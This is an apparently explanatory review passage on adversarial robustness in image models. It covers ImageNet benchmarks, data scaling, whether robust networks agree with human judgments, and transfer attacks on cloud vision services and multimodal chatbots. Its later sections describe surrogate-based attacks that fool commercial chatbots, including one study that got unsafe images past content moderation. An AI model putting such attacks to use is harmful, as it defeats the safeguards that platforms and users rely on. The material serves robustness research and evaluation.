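There is less evidence for ImageNet-A. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of network designs and training methods, includes ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C among its measures of natural robustness. It reports that adversarial training improved natural robustness for vision transformers and for MLP-Mixers, a related design without attention. A milder form of the training raised these networks' accuracy on clean pictures but lowered it for convolutional networks. The effect of adversarial training on natural pictures therefore varies with network design, and a result for ResNets may not hold for transformers.

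The result is also negative for more drastic alterations. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) tests alterations meant to hide a picture's content from a classifier while people can still recognise it. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on these pictures. Training on the obfuscated pictures gave no robustness to small-norm attacks, though it slightly improved accuracy on several other versions of ImageNet, most of all on ImageNet-C.

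### More data or better data?

Since large ordinary networks do well against some unseen attacks, their training data might be the cause. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a September 2025 study by Marco Zimmerli and colleagues, compares 36 networks that learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It uses six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
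- semi-transparent circles laid over the picture;
- semi-transparent patterns of polygons;
- objects cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background;
- ImageNet-C's corruptions;
- the paintings, sketches and other renditions in ImageNet-R.

Zimmerli and colleagues call these black-box attacks, but none of them searches for the weaknesses of a particular network. The results are closer to an ImageNet-C score than to an AutoAttack score, and it is unknown whether the same trends would hold for gradient attacks.

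Averaged over the six kinds, the success rate falls by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images. But larger networks usually train on more images (the correlation is 0.59), so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(weights)

With network size held fixed, ten times as many images lower the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many weights lower it by 12.5. Increasing the dataset from ImageNet's 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower the rate by about 13.5 points under the simple trend, but only 2 under the combined one. Most of the apparent benefit of data seems to come from the larger networks that people train on it. The 36 networks also differ in design and training, so the formula describes this collection and can't predict the effect of simply enlarging a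 dataset.

Better data seems to matter more than additional data. The largest DINOv2 network learned from 142 million carefully selected images and has the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP networks of roughly similar size learned from about 155 times as many web images and did almost as well. Four CLIP networks with the same number of weights give a closer comparison:

| Training data | Images | Average success rate of the attacks |
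|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 27.1% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 24.3% |
| DFN, filtered for quality | 2 billion | 24.0% |
| EVA-02, two collections combined | 2 billion | 18.5% |

Training on six times as much MetaCLIP data added 2.8 points. The networks trained on the two sets of 2 billion images differ by 5.5 points, but the EVA-02 network also started from pretrained weights, so its data may not explain the whole gap. When opaque circles covered much of the picture, the DFN network did worse than the one trained on the smaller MetaCLIP set. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the quality filter had removed photographs of partly hidden objects.

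They also trained ResNet-50s on pictures covered with polygon patterns. The networks were then robust to different numbers of sides, densities and opacities, but not to new colour schemes. Kang and colleagues found the same limit with their attacks. Training helps against changes that resemble the ones in training, but it is hard to predict which changes will be similar enough for a given network.

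### Where robust networks and people disagree

The small-change rule assumes that people would still give the picture the same label. If adversarial training taught networks to classify pictures more as people do, it should also help with pictures far from any ordinary photograph. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using pictures on which two robust classifiers disagree.

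They used a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, all trained against L∞ attacks at 4/255. To make a picture, they chose two of the networks, f and g, and gave each a different target class, A and B. An image generator called BigGAN turned a list of numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary search adjusted the numbers to minimise

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

This sum is small only if the first network is confident that the picture x shows A and the second is confident that it shows B. The search needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't distort it. The targets came from eight classes, including golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship. There were three pictures for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 pictures in total.

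Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, so that every picture received ten judgments. They chose between the two target classes and rated their confidence. On the pictures made to target it, each network matched people's choices about half the time:

| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The average of these figures had to be 50%, so it doesn't show that people were guessing. Every picture makes one network answer A and the other B, and people could choose only A or B, so each choice matched exactly one of the two. No network matched people's choices clearly better than the others, though the test allowed for a large lead. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, that network reached between 85.5% and 87.9%. The real results each have a margin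 of error of about four points, so the test could have missed a small lead but not a large one.

People weren't guessing either, since the majority choice of the other nine viewers predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. Agreement with the networks stayed near 50% even for pictures on which all ten people agreed, and for answers that people marked as certain. The same arithmetic keeps the average near 50% in these cases, so the results add only that no network led on the clearest pictures. When Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly, at 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

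Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers on RobustBench, which were not used to make the pictures, so the design did not fix their average agreement with people. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 points, give or take about two. Chance agreement is 50%, so the networks got a little over half of the way from guessing to human agreement. Individual networks ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, and those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more.

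The 14-point gap doesn't apply to everyday photographs. Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures that robust networks classify differently, and several of the 17 networks share a design with one of the four, so these pictures may be unusually hard for them. They also tested no ordinary classifiers, so their experiment can't show whether adversarial training made the networks more or less like people.

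Other research suggests that adversarial training moves networks closer to human perception. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments in which altering pictures to change an adversarially trained network's response also affected what people saw or how neurons in monkeys' visual cortex responded. In a 2020 study of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. When two robust networks disagreed, the pictures often had no recognizable object in them. Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN to avoid this, since such pictures can't show where people stop seeing one object and start seeing another.

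These results are compatible because a robust network can resemble people more than an ordinary network does, yet much less than people resemble each other. Adversarial training only trains a network to keep its answer the same when a training photograph changes by a tiny amount. Reznik and colleagues' pictures differ from the training photographs by much more than that, so the training gives the network no direct guidance on them.

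### Is the small-change rule worth studying?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers limited how much an attacker could change an image, although real attackers face no such limit. Someone trying to get a picture past a classifier usually doesn't care whether it looks different from the original, because nobody will compare them. Kang and colleagues take up the argument with the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to defeat ad blockers that learned from earlier adverts. The blocker's makers don't know what the next alteration will be or how large it could be.

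Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues raised a different objection in 2020, that a network can be too stable. A small-norm change sometimes alters what a picture shows, as when a few strokes turn one digit into another. A network trained to ignore all changes of that size will keep giving its old answer, which is now wrong. The objection is strongest at large budgets, such as the 16/255 at which Qin and colleagues saw parts of other objects.

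The main defence of the rule is the argument by Carlini and colleagues that a classifier which fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. The ImageNet-UA results broadly support this. In the table above, ordinary networks with no L∞ robustness keep at most about 19% average accuracy, which is a failure by any practical standard. But the robust ViT-B keeps only 26%, so passing the small-change test is far from enough to ensure wider robustness.

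The rule also makes testing easier, because if the budget is small enough, the true label stays the same and a computer can run the whole test. With larger distortions, someone has to check that people can still recognise the object, as Kaufmann and colleagues did.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue that small changes are worth studying even when attackers are not a concern. They trace adversarial examples and errors under noise to the same weakness, so they expect a defence that actually removes it to help with noise too. They want researchers to report accuracy under noise as well as adversarial robustness. However, a method that helps with noise can still make a network worse at recognising objects in fog.

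Despite its criticism of L∞ testing, ImageNet-UA still limits the attacker to a numerical budget. Each attack turns a picture x and a list of numbers δ into a distorted picture A(x, δ), and ‖δ‖ must stay below the budget. For Snow, δ sets the brightness of the flakes instead of changing the pixels directly. This allows visible changes while keeping the precision that Carlini and colleagues valued, but somebody still has to choose the distortions. A network could do well on all eight main attacks and fail on a ninth, so the rule against training on the test attacks matters as much as the attacks themselves, and it gets harder to enforce the longer the attacks are public.

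## Do ImageNet experiments predict attacks on deployed systems?

ImageNet experiments correctly predicted that adversarial examples would fool commercial services whose model, training data and labels the attacker doesn't know, but they have been much less reliable for predicting how often these attacks succeed and which surrogate models work best. The strongest recent attacks on chatbots that accept pictures as well as text succeed about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, though these rates depend heavily on how researchers score a written answer. Security researchers dispute whether real attackers use such methods at all.

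### An early test on Clarifai.com

In 2016, Liu and colleagues sent pictures to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service. They knew nothing about its network or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. For a photograph that ImageNet labels "viaduct", Clarifai returned "bridge", "sight", "arch", "river" and "sky".

They first submitted the 100 validation photographs from their transfer experiments and judged the returned labels to be correct. They then submitted 400 adversarial versions, half untargeted and half targeted. They had made 100 of each kind with VGG-16 alone and 100 with an ensemble of four networks. The service mislabeled most of the untargeted versions. The table compares the results for the targeted ones with the earlier results on ImageNet networks.

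| Surrogate | Clarifai: labels unrelated to the photograph | Clarifai: labels close to the target | Other ImageNet networks: exact target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% | 1% to 2% |
| Ensemble of four | 76% | 18% | 38% |

When the viaduct image was altered to be classified as "window screen", Clarifai returned "window", "wall", "old", "decoration" and "design". For an image of a rose hip altered to be classified as "stupa", a Buddhist monument, it returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

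The experiments on ImageNet networks correctly predicted that an ensemble would work much better than a single surrogate on Clarifai. But targeted attacks made with the ensemble succeeded only about half as often on Clarifai as on the ImageNet network left out of the ensemble, even though any Clarifai label close to the target counted as a success. The researchers judged closeness themselves, and they used the same large perturbations as in their ImageNet tests, so these rates are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed with the smaller perturbations typically allowed today.

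### Four cloud services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran a much larger test on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They used each of 180 combinations of surrogate and attack to alter the same 200 photographs, 20 from each of ten ImageNet classes, producing 36,000 adversarial pictures.

Scoring them was difficult because these services return several labels, each with a confidence score, from lists that don't match ImageNet's. One service labelled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). Top-1 scoring would count that as an error. Mao and colleagues therefore read each service's answers to the unaltered photographs and listed the acceptable labels for every class by hand. They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% on Google and AWS, and below 10% on Aliyun and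 Baidu, which give low scores to many of their labels. They then calculated two rates:

- the misclassification rate, which is the share of altered pictures that get no acceptable label for the original class;
- the matching rate, which is the share that get an acceptable label for the wrong class the surrogate had predicted.

A picture can match without being misclassified if the service names both objects. If the lists leave out valid synonyms, the misclassification rate will be too high and the matching rate too low.

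Averaged over all the attacks built on ResNets, the misclassification rate ranged from 6.4% to 23.2% across services, and the matching rate from 2.9% to 10.0%. Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the services, since they cover only ten classes and depend on handmade lists. A skilled attacker could probably achieve higher rates, because none of the nine attacks used momentum or the other techniques that improve transfer.

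Several findings from laboratory tests did not hold on the services:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the cloud services |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than many-step ones | Held: FGSM's misclassification rate was about 7 points higher than PGD's |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held in part: matching rates were low, but clearly above zero |
| Examples built on VGG networks transfer best | Failed: no family of networks was best overall |
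| Simpler surrogates work better | Failed: VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs |
| Giving the wrong class a larger lead in raw score helps | Failed: a larger lead often made no difference |

The choice of surrogate mattered little. Among the ResNet-based attacks, differences between the services explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates, and differences between the attack methods explained another 24%. The surrogate's starting weights and training images together explained about 1%, and its depth explained almost nothing. Starting from ImageNet weights made the surrogate more accurate, but it lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. Adversarial training of the surrogate changed each rate by at most one point. Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of medium depth works best. Their VGG results support this, since VGG-16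 did about 8 points better than the others, but their three ResNets performed alike on the cloud services.

Mao and colleagues also tested random noise. They moved every colour value up or down at random by a tenth of the full range, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns on each picture until one fooled the surrogate. These patterns, made without gradients, caused misclassification rates of 16.5% to 39.1%, higher on every service than the average for the ResNet-based attacks. A tenth of the range is about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, well above the usual limit of 16, so some of the apparent transfer may have been ordinary sensitivity to noise.

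### Multimodal chatbots

A multimodal chatbot usually contains an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers for the language model to use. Many chatbots use encoders like CLIP, whose weights are public, so researchers now often use CLIP as the surrogate instead of an ImageNet classifier. Broadly, they alter a picture until the surrogate's representation of it is close to that of a different picture or word they have chosen.

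*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares such an attack, UnivIntruder, with older ones. UnivIntruder adds the same pattern to every picture to make the victim classify it as a hen. The researchers altered 100 random ImageNet validation images by at most 16/255, submitted them by hand and asked each chatbot to classify them. The table also gives each attack's average success on ImageNet classifiers.

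| Attack | ImageNet classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSheet | 52.9% | 5% | 4% | 11% |
| FFT | 65.3% | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| C-GNC | 66.9% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| UnivIntruder | 69.7% | 80% | 64% | 54% |

FFT, C-GNC and UnivIntruder are almost equally strong on ImageNet classifiers, but only UnivIntruder works well on the chatbots. This is the clearest evidence that a good result on ImageNet classifiers can fail to predict success elsewhere. The default budget for the ImageNet tests was 32/255, twice the budget for the chatbots, but UnivIntruder faced the same reduction. Each chatbot result comes from only 100 pictures, but the margin of error of up to about ten points is far too small to explain the gap between UnivIntruder and the other two. Using CLIP is not enough by itself, because the average success of FFT and C-GNC on ImageNet classifiers fell to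 11.2% and 28.2% when the researchers gave them a CLIP surrogate.

Newer studies use more pictures and newer chatbots. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) paired each of 1,000 source photographs from the 2017 contest set with a target picture from another collection. They built the adversarial examples on five public models, including three versions of CLIP, with a budget of 16/255. Each chatbot then described the altered picture and the target picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success.

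| Attack | Six open-source chatbots | Six commercial chatbots | Five newer commercial chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-v2 | 74.7% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| MPCAttack | 78.5% | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| IAU-FOA (the new attack) | 86.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

Jia and colleagues tested eight attacks on public and commercial chatbots. The attacks ranked in the same order by average success rate on both groups, so results on public chatbots were a good guide to which attack would work best on commercial ones. However, every attack had a higher average success rate on the public chatbots.

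The last column comes from tests in August 2026. The new attack's success rate was 55.7% to 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The GPT and Claude models resisted the attack better than their predecessors in the study, GPT-5.5 (69.6%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%).

A month earlier, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *One Attack to Fool Them All* an average success rate of 77.1% against ten leading commercial chatbots, using only three versions of CLIP as surrogates. Longer reasoning was not a reliable defence and sometimes made the attack more effective. They also got unsafe images past content moderation, which a real attacker is more likely to want than a wrong caption.

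The choice of pictures can change these results a lot. Jia and colleagues tested defences such as JPEG compression on only 100 pairs of pictures. Without any defence, their attack's average success rate was 85.5% on those pairs, compared with 75.0% on the full 1,000. The two older attacks in the table also scored about ten points higher on the smaller set, so its pictures were evidently easier to attack. JPEG compression lowered the new attack's success rate by only about five points, half the difference between the two sets.

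These studies make little use of ImageNet itself. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also takes 1,000 photographs from the 2017 contest and tests them on 15 models. But neither study needs ImageNet's labels, because the attack aims to make a model produce a description that resembles the target picture's. Both studies keep mainly the photographs from the older experiments, and Jia and colleagues also keep the 16/255 limit.

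### When the answer is a sentence

An ImageNet classifier must choose one of 1,000 classes, whereas a chatbot can name two objects, hedge, or point out that the picture looks altered. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a monkey behind wire mesh to make a chatbot report a hen. The answers below are invented examples of the five types that Xu and colleagues distinguish, and the percentages are their results for GPT-4o. The last three columns apply different definitions of a successful attack.

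| Answer | Share of answers | Only the hen is named | The hen is named as a real object | The monkey is not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A hen behind wire mesh" | 16% | Success | Success | Success |
| "A monkey and a hen behind mesh" | 38% | Failure | Success | Failure |
| "A cat behind mesh" | 4% | Failure | Failure | Success |
| "A monkey, with a faint hen laid over the picture" | 24% | Failure | Failure | Failure |
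| "A monkey behind mesh" | 18% | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| **Success rate** | | **16%** | **54%** | **20%** |

Xu and colleagues use the definition that gives 54%. The best definition depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a picture to turn up in searches for "hen" needs only that word in the description. To hide a forbidden object from a filter, an attacker needs its name to disappear from the description, which happened in 20% of cases.

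Rating the similarity of two descriptions avoids sorting answers by hand, but researchers still have to choose how similar the descriptions must be for an attack to count as successful. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) includes results with a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5. In both that paper and the study by Jia and colleagues, an older attack, M-Attack, reached an average similarity of about 0.255 on GPT-5.4. But its success rate was 21.9% with the lower threshold and 2.1% with the higher one, so a tenfold difference between two papers can come almost entirely from the threshold.

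*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) uses a simpler test, in which the chatbot has to say whether a picture and a text match after an attack has altered the pair. The attack doesn't have to produce a particular wrong description, so its success rates aren't comparable with those for targeted attacks. The photographs also come from another collection, Flickr30k.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

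Attackers may not use an attack even if it works on a commercial service. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics, and that people who protect working systems have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. When presenting the paper in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

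The researchers also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that people had known for decades.

A deployed model is also part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and the outer layers are meant to stop attacks that require many attempts. An attacker has to get past every layer and may not see the result immediately. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues object in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*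 (2020) had already said it was unclear how the standard rules for adversarial examples apply to deployed vision models.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A victim may never notice an attack whose changes are too small to see, so such attacks could easily be missing from incident databases. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their claim, and they still consider the laboratory findings significant. Their search also predates the 2025 and 2026 attacks on chatbots.

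The objection is stronger for some kinds of data than for others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for network intrusion detection software. Outsiders can't obtain that software's gradients, and they can't freely change the features it examines because those features depend on one another. These obstacles do little to protect an image service, because an attacker can compute gradients on a downloaded surrogate and change any pixel in an uploaded picture.

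The main reply is that worst-case tests are not meant to show which attacks are common. Xu and colleagues describe white-box attacks as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability, and Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. If a defence fails against a fully informed attacker, its makers know it has a weakness, even if nobody is exploiting it yet. This is a good reason to keep running such tests, but the bound covers only the changes the test allows.

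A company deciding which attacks to prepare for also needs to know how much money and time each would take an attacker, but researchers seldom measure this. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Researchers usually count queries to the attacked system instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winner submitted last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.
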